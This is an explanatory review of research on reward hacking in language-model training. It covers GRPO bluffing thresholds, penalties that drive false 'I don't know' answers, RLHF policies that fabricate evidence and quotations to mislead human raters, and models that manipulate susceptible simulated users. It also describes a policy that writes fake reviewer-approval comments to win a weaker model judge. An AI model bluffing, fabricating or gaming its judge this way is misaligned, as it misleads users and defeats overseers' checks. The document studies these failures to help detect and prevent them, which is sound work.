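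Suppose that *k* of the *n* answers in a GRPO group are bluffs and the rest are attempts. The group's expected average reward is [*kb* + (*n* − *k*)*pr*]/*n*, and subtracting it gives

expected advantage of a bluff = (*b* − *pr*) × (*n* − *k*)/*n*

expected advantage of an attempt = (*pr* − *b*) × *k*/*n*

In every group that contains both, training favours the bluff if *b* is larger than *pr* and the attempt if *pr* is larger. The prediction is that honesty survives when

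*pr*/*b* > 1

The researchers tested this in seven conditions, with several runs at different payoffs in each. They counted a run as surviving if the policy still gave the honest verdict at least 60% of the time at the end, and as collapsed if it did so at most 20% of the time. "Sharpened" models had extra training beforehand that rewarded only valid evidence.

| Task and model | *p* before training | Nearest *pr*/*b* where every run collapsed | Nearest *pr*/*b* where every run survived |
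|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, two-step proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Puzzles, three-step proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, sharpened | 0.77 | none collapsed | 1.07 |
| Programs, first model | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Programs, second model | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run above 1 collapsed. The rule is less exact below 1, since some runs between 0.9 and 1 did not collapse either. Many of the limits in the table are each based on a single run, and the gap between the limits for programs is wide.

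The puzzles with three-step proofs show how much *p* matters. The researchers set *b* to 0.6 and *r* to about 0.83 (*r*/*b* = 1.39) for both models. The original model had a *p* of 0.66, so an attempt earned about 0.55 on average, less than the 0.6 for a bluff (*pr*/*b* = 0.92). The sharpened model had a *p* of 0.77, so an attempt earned 0.64 on average (*pr*/*b* = 1.07). Both models began by giving the honest verdict about 95% of the time. Over three runs per model, the original model's rate fell to between 4% and 15% by step 40 and ended between 20% and 47%, while the sharpened model's rate never fell below 67% and ended between 78% and 82%. A developer who copies another team's rewards without measuring *p* on their own model may therefore get the opposite result. The extra training had also changed the sharpened model in another way that helps honesty, so the higher *p* may not account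 for the whole difference.

### Paying for "I don't know"

The mathematics row in the table comes from a different kind of reward, with 1 point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know" and a deduction of λ for a wrong answer. A policy that is right with probability *p* expects *p* − λ(1 − *p*) from answering, so it should answer only if

λ < *p*/(1 − *p*)

This is Chow's rule, from a 1970 paper on when a classifier should decline to decide. If λ is 3, for example, the policy should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

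Saying "I don't know" now gives the sure payoff, so a policy can collapse into dishonestly claiming ignorance of things it knows. The model Bottman and Oblomkov used was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, which puts the limit at 2.34. With penalties below the limit, it kept answering nearly every problem. With a penalty four times the limit, it said "I don't know" to at least 99% of new problems, including every one it had solved eight times out of eight before training. Under Chow's rule, applied to each problem separately, it would have answered those. A penalty that is too high for a policy's average accuracy can therefore make it say "I don't know" even to problems it reliably solves.

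A penalty 25% above the limit did not cause this harm, and the policy still answered 94% of problems. Within 40 steps, its accuracy passed the 75% that this penalty required, before it could stop answering.

In these runs, comparison with a reference answer caught every mistake. Suppose instead that a weaker judge catches only a share *q* of wrong answers, passes the rest as right and raises no false alarms. By the same reasoning, the policy should then answer whenever λ is less than 1/[*q*(1 − *p*)] − 1. If the policy is right half the time, the penalty above which it should admit ignorance is 1 with a perfect judge and about 12 with a judge that catches 15% of errors. On questions where that weaker judge is reliable, a penalty of 12 would stop the policy from answering unless it was more than 92% sure.

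### The early dip and the ceiling

The comparison of *pr* with *b* considers only buggy programs, but the policy also trains on correct ones. There "correct" is the right answer, and rewarding it makes the policy more inclined to say "correct" about buggy programs too. Including this effect, Bottman and Oblomkov find that a training step makes the policy more honest when

*p̃r*/*b* > 1 + κ

Here *p̃* is the same acceptance rate as *p*, but weighted towards the programs on which the policy still gives both verdicts. The new term κ measures the pull of the correct programs:

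κ = *s* × (*W*<sub>o</sub>*c*)/(*W*<sub>t</sub>*b*)

*W*<sub>o</sub> measures how undecided the policy still is about correct programs, and *W*<sub>t</sub> measures the same for buggy ones. A program adds 1/4 to its total if the two verdicts are equally likely, and nothing if the verdict is always the same. *c* is how much less the wrong verdict earns than the right one on correct programs. The last factor, *s*, measures how strongly training on correct programs moves the verdict on buggy ones. It would be 0 if training on correct programs had no effect on those verdicts, and 1 if the model treated all programs alike. It was 0.89 and 0.99 in the two programming models, so the models hardly distinguished correct programs from buggy ones in this respect.

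At the start of training, 1 + κ corresponded to a *pr*/*b* of about 2.1 for both models. During training, the policy becomes more certain about the correct programs, *W*<sub>o</sub> shrinks, and κ falls towards zero. A run with *pr*/*b* between 1 and 2.1 should therefore become less honest at first and recover later.

The results for the first programming model follow this pattern. The table shows the share of programs the model judged correctly before training and after 100 steps.

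| *pr*/*b* | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% |
| 2.00 | 74% | 79% |
| 3.00 | 93% | 45% |

At 1.25, the share of bugs the policy reported fell from 66% to almost zero by step 20, stayed there until about step 60 and then climbed to 39%. A developer who stopped this run early would have thought the reward had failed. In another run at 1.25, the researchers left out the correct programs, which sets κ to zero, and the dip disappeared. But by step 30 the policy was calling every correct program buggy.

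The same happens, less completely, when the reward for the honest verdict is too high. The researchers estimate that above about 2.2 for programs, the model starts reporting bugs in correct programs too. At 3.00, the first model found 93% of the bugs but also reported bugs in more than half of the correct programs. A developer who counted only the bugs it reported would have picked this run as the most honest. The second programming model behaved similarly, calling 52% of correct programs correct at 3.00, down from 74% before training.

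### Why the check has to respond to quality

The runs that survived just below the threshold did so because their attempts improved. In such a run, bluffs earn more at first, so attempts become rarer, but a growing share of the remaining attempts are valid. Honesty recovers if *p* rises enough before the attempts disappear, which is the race in the paper's title.

To show that the check was responsible, Bottman and Oblomkov compared it with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with a probability equal to the model's starting *p*. The average reward was therefore the same at first, but better evidence did not increase it. At a ratio of 0.95 on the two-step puzzles, all four runs with the checker dipped and then recovered, ending 68% to 85% honest. Their *p* had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which brought *pr*/*b* above 1. All four lottery runs collapsed. In the nine matched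 pairs below the threshold, five of the checked runs survived, two collapsed and two ended in between, while every lottery run collapsed.

The race is close, and two runs that differ only in the order of the training data can end differently. A model of the race predicted that each of the three checked runs on the three-step puzzles at 0.92 had a 4% to 13% chance of recovering within 160 steps. The researchers recorded this prediction before the runs finished, and none of them recovered.

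A weak judge may behave more like the lottery than like the checker. If it accepts sound and unsound evidence at nearly the same rate, the policy gains little reward by improving its evidence, and a policy that starts below the threshold is likely to stay there. This is an inference from the lottery runs, since the researchers didn't test such a judge.

### Starting generous and then cutting the reward

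Because *p* can rise during training, a policy may later stay honest under rewards that would not have kept it honest at the start. Bottman and Oblomkov propose giving a large reward for checked evidence at first, then lowering it once the policy's current *p* is high enough for *pr*/*b* to exceed 1 at the lower reward.

On the two-step puzzles, they trained a model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, which raised *p* to 0.87. They then cut the payoff to a level that would have given a ratio of 0.95 at the original *p* but gave 1.06 at the new one. Bluffs reappeared and rose to about 8% of answers before declining, and honesty stayed between 89% and 99%. In runs trained at the lower payoff from the start, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% before recovering. When the lottery replaced the checker during the first 100 steps, *p* didn't rise, and honesty fell to 29% after the payoff cut before recovering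 to 83%.

The sharpened model on the three-step puzzles followed the same schedule, with its extra training as the generous phase. There, honesty survived only with this schedule. Both tests used puzzles, where setting the reward for the honest verdict too high did little damage. On programs, a generous phase with a reward above the ceiling would teach the policy to call correct programs buggy, and nobody has shown that it would unlearn this after the reward was cut.

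### Whether the collapsed policies were bluffing

A policy that keeps saying a conclusion follows when it doesn't may be bluffing, or training may have destroyed its ability to tell. Most of the figures above can't separate these explanations because they measure only whether the verdict was right. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether the conclusion follows. They fitted it before reinforcement learning and applied it unchanged to the collapsed models.

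In ten collapsed models on the two-step puzzles, the probe still scored a puzzle whose conclusion follows higher than one whose conclusion doesn't 92% to 99% of the time. The models still contained the information but had stopped reporting it. This is better evidence of dishonesty than most experiments in this area offer, although a model doesn't necessarily believe the information that a probe can extract from it.

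However, the scores themselves had shifted, so with its original cut-off the probe now misclassified 55% to 98% of the puzzles whose conclusions don't follow. A developer who had fitted such a probe before training and used it to detect bluffs would have missed most of them in most of these models.

### Applying the threshold to a model judge

The researchers trained models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters for at most 200 steps, and they did each programming run only once. They also deliberately rewarded the verdict "correct" without checking it. They could have checked it by running hidden tests, but they wanted each buggy program to represent one that real tests miss.

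They also left out standard GRPO's division by the spread of rewards in each group. The division gives more weight to groups with a small spread, which can move the threshold. On the two-step puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that the threshold would fall to *r* = *b*, or *pr*/*b* = 0.77. They haven't tested this, so the threshold of *pr*/*b* = 1 is only a rough guide for developers using standard GRPO.

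A program did the checking, which is the most important difference for a developer with a weaker judge. The program accepted only valid evidence, so the policy could raise *p* only by producing better evidence or by avoiding hard cases. On the two-step puzzles, nearly all of the rise came from better evidence. With a language model or a person as the judge, *p* is the rate at which the judge accepts evidence, valid or not. The policy can then also raise *p* by writing flawed evidence that the judge mistakes for valid, and *pr*/*b* would rise above 1 just as it does when the policy is becoming more honest.

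## Whether training on human approval makes models more convincing without making them more correct

When a policy's answers start to win more approval, the developer can't tell from the reward whether the answers have improved or only become more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran the first direct test of this with human evaluators. They compared approval with the ground truth before and after training, and found that approval rose while correctness barely changed. A later review of their code changes how this result should be interpreted, because it found that on one of the two tasks the policy had seen only a small part of the text it had to answer questions about, and the judge had seen none of it.

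### Correctness, approval and reward

Wen and colleagues score each answer in three ways. They check it against an answer key for correctness, and a person with limited time rates it. The training reward comes from an automatic stand-in for the human rating, because people can't rate every answer in a training run.

Training directly raises only the reward, which comes from a stand-in for human judges. Because the stand-in imitates people, it may share their weaknesses, so a model that learns to exploit it may fool people too. The researchers call this "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended", to distinguish it from cases where researchers deliberately instruct or train a model to mislead.

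The study used two tasks. In QuALITY, a reading test, the model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chooses between the correct answer to a question and the most tempting wrong one, and argues for its choice. In APPS, a set of programming problems, the model writes a Python program, which counts as correct if it passes all the problem's tests (34 on average).

For QuALITY, the researchers trained policies with two different reward models. They trained the task-specific one to imitate people's verdicts on answers and arguments from an earlier debate study, and the general one on users' comparisons of two chatbots' replies from the website Chatbot Arena. For APPS, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The rule's verdicts correlated with the evaluators'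 verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

The policies were small, with 7 billion parameters each. After training, 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering judged the QuALITY answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run the code on their own test cases. The researchers had dropped candidate evaluators who simply agreed with the model or tested carelessly. They paid more for correct verdicts and didn't tell evaluators which version of the policy had written an answer.

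### More approval for the same number of correct answers

Approval rose in all three training set-ups, but correctness hardly changed. The table gives wrongful approvals only for questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so that the two figures cover the same questions.

| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
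| Evaluators' wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrongful approvals, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance at judging its answers. Reduced effort doesn't explain this, because they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model on QuALITY and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs on APPS. The result wasn't caused by a few gullible people either, since between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes after training. The APPS result is statistically the weakest (p = 0.049) because it rests on only ten people.

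A simple identity shows how approval can rise without any improvement:

approval = correctness × approval of right answers + (1 − correctness) × wrongful approval

Suppose half of a model's answers are right both before and after training, and evaluators approve 70% of the right answers each time. If they approve 41% of the wrong answers before training, their overall approval rate is 55.5%. If training raises that 41% to 65%, the overall rate rises to 67.5%. A developer who tracked only approval would report a gain of 12 points, although the model is right no more often than before.

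As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on correctness. Correctness improved, and wrongful approvals rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. On QuALITY, these policies had no incentive to argue well, so their explanations were unconvincing and evaluators chose "not sure" more often. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made wrong answers more convincing.

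### How the trained policies convinced people

On QuALITY, the policies made up evidence both before and after training, but did it better after training. One question was about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals. The trained policy supported the wrong answer with economic figures that the researchers describe as fabricated, and an evaluator gave those figures as a reason for agreeing. The trained policies also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. Their arguments were more consistent too. Before training, a policy sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed easily.

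On APPS, the trained policy wrote programs that were harder to read, with fewer functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow a program had to rely on testing it, and the trained policy's faulty programs often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. The trained policy also made fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

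In one example, training produced a worse program that was more likely to win approval. The original policy's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its code was well organised, so an evaluator could easily find the mistake. The trained policy's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, but it passed every test the evaluator tried.

### Whether the policies knew their answers were wrong

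These results measure correctness and approval, not honesty, but Wen and colleagues also tried to detect misleading output with a probe. Earlier researchers had used this method on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a certain trigger appears, and the probe scored a bad program above a good one 99.3% of the time. On the model trained with RLHF, an improved version of the probe did little better than guessing.

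The researchers conclude that methods tested on deliberately misleading models may fail on models that become misleading by accident. This is a sensible warning, but the probe may have failed for another reason. The sleeper agent's flaws depend on a trigger it can recognise, while a policy that merely makes mistakes may have nothing inside it that marks them as mistakes. We therefore can't tell from the probe's failure whether the policy was lying. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted their probe to the task itself, and it gave much better evidence that their collapsed policies still had the right answers.

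### The missing text

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this work and first reran the QuALITY experiment with the general reward model. As in the original experiment, the reward rose during training and accuracy fell somewhat. But their trained policies each chose a single letter, either A or B, in about 98% of answers. Even the original team's released model from before reinforcement learning chose B 88.5% of the time.

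The cause was in the code, which cut each story down to fit a limit of 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check whether the shortened text was still enough to settle each question. It wasn't for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. This check is fairly reliable, since GPT-4o answered more than 90% of the questions correctly when it had the full text.

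The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, but no part of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the story. The original paper's table of training data lists these inputs without the story, but the paper doesn't discuss the omission and calls its method a standard RLHF pipeline.

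A policy that always chooses B is bluffing rather than hiding an answer it knows to be correct, because it couldn't have known the answer to most of the questions. The invented quotations are closer to dishonesty, because the policy presented them as coming from the story when it had seen only the beginning. But nobody measured what the policy believed about them.

### Training again with the full story

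Chandna and colleagues then fixed the problems and trained a policy. They gave the whole story to both the policy and the reward model, and replaced Llama 2, which can't read the longest stories in full, with the newer Llama 3.1. They also changed the prompts so that the policy reasoned before choosing an answer and the reward model could see which quotations matched the story word for word.

With these changes, reward and accuracy rose together. The critique gives the rise in accuracy as 36% to 70% in one place and 49% to 72% in another. Guessing between the two options would give 50%, so the 36% figure may be low because it counts answers that ran out of space before reaching a choice, which the critique describes as common early in training. Either way, the policy became much more accurate, whereas the original policy had stayed at about 50%.

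To test how much the missing text mattered, the researchers ran an ablation that kept the newer model and the new prompts but again shortened the stories for the policy and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, so the policy needed the full text to learn to answer correctly. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the result did not meet the researchers' definition of reward hacking.

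The critique attributes the reward hacking in the original simulation entirely to the missing text. Its own ablation contradicts this, because the hacking was gone even with the text missing. Either the newer model or the new prompts must have made a difference, and the researchers didn't test these separately. They also define reward hacking narrowly. Their definition excludes a policy whose reward rises while its accuracy stays at 50%, even though such a policy would be getting more convincing without getting more correct, which is what Wen and colleagues set out to measure.

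The team had a tight budget, and each run took about three days on eight high-end graphics processors. They didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would approve fewer wrong answers from the repaired policy. They also didn't retrain with the task-specific reward model, although it was missing the same text.

The critics looked at the programming task but didn't retrain on it. The task's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense code, which could partly explain why the trained policy's programs were harder to read. Still, the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result.

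### The reply and what survives

The original team's reply appeared with the first version of the critique in December 2025. They said they had withheld the story from the task-specific reward model on purpose, to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long article. Earlier debate studies had also used judges who couldn't read the text. The team described their policies as "model organisms", models that researchers build with a fault to study it. They had never instructed the policies to deceive or rewarded deception as such, so they still considered the deception unintended. They added that many developers cut long texts during training, although leading laboratories can probably avoid this.

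The argument about hurried raters is reasonable for the reward model but less so for the policy, because a rater's lack of time doesn't explain why the policy couldn't read the story. People who ask a chatbot about a document normally give it the document. The comparison with debate studies is also imperfect, because judges in the study that supplied the human verdicts had a tool that showed whether quotations were real. The reward model had no such tool, so the policy lost no reward for fabricating quotations.

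The human results are still valid measurements. People approved more wrong answers from the trained policies even with the passage in front of them. Arguments shaped by a judge that couldn't see the passage therefore also persuaded people who could see it but had little time. A developer should expect the same wherever a judge lacks the information to tell right answers from wrong ones, because such a judge has little to reward besides convincing writing.

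The QuALITY experiment doesn't show how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, because it combined an uninformed judge with an uninformed policy, and accuracy improved when both could read the story. The APPS experiment is better evidence that an incomplete check is enough to cause the effect, because its reward came from tests that ran the code, and its evaluators could run the code too. But it is a single experiment with ten evaluators, a 7-billion-parameter model and some truncated problems, and the size of the effect in a modern training run is unknown.

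A developer can check for the same faults in their own training before trusting a rise in approval. They can read a sample of the exact text that the policy and the judge receive, and ask a strong model whether the questions can be answered from it. They can count how often the policy gives each answer, which would have exposed the 98% preference for one letter. They can also have people with full information confirm which questions both the old and new versions get wrong, then see whether the usual raters approve more of the new version's answers to those questions.

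### What people prefer when they compare answers

Earlier evidence comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user at the expense of the truth. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five AI assistants on four kinds of writing task. They also found, in existing data comparing responses, that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. People and the reward models trained on their preferences sometimes chose a convincing sycophantic response over a correct one. Selecting responses that such a reward model scored highly, or training a model to score highly, sometimes made responses less truthful.

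This evidence supports two steps of the argument, that people sometimes reward convincing errors and that training can pass this preference on to a model. It doesn't directly test whether ordinary training produces answers that fool people because, as Wen and colleagues point out, the responses in Sharma and colleagues' human studies came from a model explicitly instructed to deceive.

To study when sycophancy appears, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of models from five families, from the base model (which has only learned to predict text) to the released assistant. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every version with further training. When the objection named an alternative, most of the versions with further training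 gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

That result bears on honesty more directly than most, because a model that abandons an answer it would otherwise give firmly may be saying something it doesn't believe. But it may also be revising its estimate in response to the user. The further training included imitating example answers as well as training on preferences, so the comparison doesn't show that human approval alone caused the change.

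Giving in to a user is also different from convincing one. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on sycophancy and found that it doesn't evaluate how people perceive the responses. A high sycophancy score therefore can't replace measuring how often people approve wrong answers.

### When users supply the reward

The people who rate answers may be paid annotators or ordinary users pressing a thumbs-up button. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom responded well to manipulation. The models learned to manipulate and deceive these users. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with everyone else.

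A developer who checks a random sample of conversations could easily miss this, because only about two in every 100 would involve a susceptible user. The study is evidence of what such rewards can teach a model, but it can't show how many real users would reward manipulation, because its designers decided how the simulated users would react.

Carroll also co-wrote the critique of Wen and colleagues' experiment. The critics accept the general danger and say that training on user feedback has already led production systems to mislead people. They question how much the faulty experiment can reveal about training on feedback from paid annotators, which they consider importantly different from user feedback.

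### How persuasive current models are

A developer needs to know how easily a capable model could persuade a human judge, even if ordinary training doesn't aim at persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of selecting a chatbot's replies for persuasiveness. They trained a reward model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive.

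This method made two Llama models more persuasive, by 2.32 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Commercial models had a smaller persuasive gain, averaging 0.63 points. The method didn't change the chatbot's weights, so it is weaker than reinforcement learning, which can also teach a model to write kinds of replies it would never have written before.

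The loss of accuracy seems to be a side effect. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. Responses in the persuasive conditions tended to contain more claims of every kind. This fits a model that gains approval by writing more, without any aim of deceiving.

A comparison of two releases of GPT-4o comes closer to ordinary commercial training. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The researchers attribute the difference to changes in training after the initial text-prediction stage. They couldn't observe what OpenAI had changed, so the comparison can't establish whether training on human approval contributed.

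More recent models can persuade better than skilled people. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, about 6,900 people held nearly 19,000 text conversations with human persuaders or AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On ten questions of British policy, the AI models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics, researched them beforehand and could win cash prizes. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.6 was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to a charity.

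The people being persuaded were poor judges of accuracy. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. This suggests that raters who reward answers for being informative may also reward invented facts.

The experiments differ from training in that the researchers told the models to persuade, so the results show what the models can do under instruction, not what RLHF makes them do. Agreement with a policy also isn't right or wrong in the way an answer on QuALITY is, and nobody paid these participants to check claims. The effect on opinions had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. But a rater in training gives a verdict within minutes, so this fading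 would come too late to affect the reward.

The models' advantage depended heavily on how much they wrote. They normally wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers slowed them down and shortened their messages to match the debaters', they made about 12 claims, and their lead over debaters who had trained against the AI disappeared. A developer could similarly limit the length of answers shown to raters. But accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive in these conversations, so a limit might make right answers less convincing along with wrong ones. The developer would have to test against ground truth whether the limit helps raters tell them apart.

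## Watching for a policy that learns to persuade a weaker model judge

People can rate only a small share of a policy's answers, but a model judge can grade every answer in a training run. The policy therefore gets far more practice at winning a model judge's approval than a human rater's. Often, the judge's reward and the policy's true accuracy rise together at first, because a better answer is one way to win approval, but later accuracy peaks and starts to fall while the reward keeps rising. A developer who tracks only the reward would miss this decline.

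### Early measurements of the peak

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the standard reference for this pattern. Human ratings were too expensive to collect throughout a run, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences, and then optimised policies against the smaller models. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

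They plotted the gold score against *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has drifted from the starting model. For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted well except very close to the start:

gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly further optimisation reduces it. The curve peaks at *d* = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup>, where its slope is zero. Larger reward models had about the same α but a smaller β, so their peaks were later and higher.

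Random error in the reward model can't easily explain the fall in quality. Suppose the model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed and equally variable. An answer that scores one point higher is then half a point better on average, so the reward overstates the gains, but quality still rises with it. For quality to fall, there must be another kind of error, such as the reward model consistently overrating a type of bad answer that the policy learns to write.

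Gao and colleagues expected a larger policy to exploit the reward model sooner, but the gold scores of policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points. This is mildly reassuring for developers with weak judges, although the evidence comes from only two sizes of GPT-3-era model. Penalizing drift from the starting model acted like stopping training early and didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given distance. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), earlier researchers found the same rise and fall when they trained policies directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

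### A weaker judge for competition mathematics

In a 2026 Google DeepMind study, Kenton and colleagues measured accuracy against the correct answers instead of a gold reward model. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers kept unchanged. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The judge could solve about 66% of them itself, and the policy passed that level soon after training began.

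For each problem, the policy reasoned privately and then wrote a solution for the judge, which decided whether the final answer was correct. The researchers collected eight separate verdicts on every solution and used the share of approvals as the main reward. They used the reference answers only to measure accuracy, and held out half of the problems for validation.

The study is mainly about adding a critic, but it also includes runs with only a policy and a judge. In those runs, accuracy on the validation problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined as the reward kept rising. A policy trained on the reference answers reached 77.3%. The comparison uses three runs with the judge and one with the reference answers.

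A developer who stopped training at the peak would lose less than five points by using this judge, and would have a policy more accurate than the judge. But the reward doesn't show when accuracy has peaked, and a developer who needs a judge because there are no reference answers can't measure accuracy directly.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

To follow the judge's reliability during training, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well yes-or-no verdicts agree with the truth. It is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth and −1 if every verdict is wrong. The calculation uses four counts:

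- TP: right answers that the judge passes
- FN: right answers that it rejects
- FP: wrong answers that it passes (wrongful approvals)
- TN: wrong answers that it rejects

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The next table is an invented example with 1,000 answers from each of three checkpoints.

| | Start | Accuracy peak | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers passed (TP) | 585 | 684 | 637 |
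| Right answers rejected (FN) | 65 | 36 | 13 |
| Wrong answers passed (FP) | 105 | 140 | 280 |
| Wrong answers rejected (TN) | 245 | 140 | 70 |
| Policy's accuracy | 65.0% | 72.0% | 65.0% |
| Answers the judge passes | 69.0% | 82.4% | 91.7% |
| Share of verdicts that are right | 83.0% | 82.4% | 70.7% |
| MCC | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.31 |

For the first column, the formula gives 136,500 / 220,595, or 0.62. By the accuracy peak, the judge passes half of the wrong answers instead of 30%. The share of right verdicts hardly reflects this, because the policy now gives more right answers and the judge passes nearly all of them. But the MCC falls to 0.53 while accuracy is still rising.

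For yes-or-no verdicts, the MCC equals the correlation ρ in Dorner and colleagues' limit on how many expert labels a judge can save. In this example, using the judge makes each expert label equivalent to at most 1.6 labels at the start of training and 1.1 late in training.

The MCC can also fall when the judge hasn't changed. If the policy's accuracy rose to 90% and the judge still passed 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the MCC would drop from 0.62 to 0.49. A developer should therefore check the judge's two error rates as well as the MCC. Rising accuracy can't explain the later decline in MCC in Kenton and colleagues' runs, because accuracy was falling then too.

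### How the policy won approval

The researchers analyzed the solutions, partly with automated tools, and found that the policy had come to rely on unjustified shortcuts and authoritative language. It also added comments written as if they came from the judge or a reviewer. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge had instructions to ignore persuasive language.

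Although the judge's weights did not change, its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. They often repeated the policy's steps and accepted its assumptions.

In one problem, a secretary receives nine letters during the day, each placed on top of the pile, and types whichever is on top when there is time. The secretary has typed letter 8 before lunch, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch. A policy late in training assumed that letter 9 would be typed first after lunch, and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 could come at any point among the others or could have been typed already. The judge repeated the policy's assumption, confirmed the arithmetic based on it and approved the answer.

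Making the judge commit to its own answer first, as Zhou did, would help with this kind of mistake. But a judge that can solve only two-thirds of the problems would then reject many right answers.

These results are about correctness, and the study didn't test whether the policy believed its wrong answers. The comments made to look like a reviewer's approval are misleading even when the answer is right, but the reward and accuracy figures don't measure that.

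### What made the policy exploit the judge sooner

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The judge was then unlikely to solve the problems itself, and the policy learned to exploit it much faster.

Training on a fifth of the problems also made the training reward rise faster, and accuracy on the validation problems was worse. Two attempts to help the judge made the results worse. When the judge compared two solutions instead of grading one, the policy exploited it sooner, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. When the policy had to write short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and eventually fell faster.

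The researchers also tried instructing the policy to give convincing wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about the same peak as without it. They think this happened because solving the problem was still the easier way to win approval. This suggests that a weak judge can correct some deliberate deception early in training, although a model following a prompt may be easier to correct than one that has learned to deceive.

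Testing a policy on new problems can show whether it has just memorised the training set, but is much less useful for detecting persuasion. The policy earned much less on new problems than on training problems when the reward came from reference answers, but the gap was far smaller when it came from the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from question to question, while mathematical skills are more specific. A policy that has learned to persuade the judge will therefore also get high rewards on new problems.

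### When a stronger judge approves too

Asking a stronger judge to grade some of the answers does not always catch this. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a case where it fails in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used general requests that have no answer key, such as writing an essay. Their gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which scored responses from 0 to 9.

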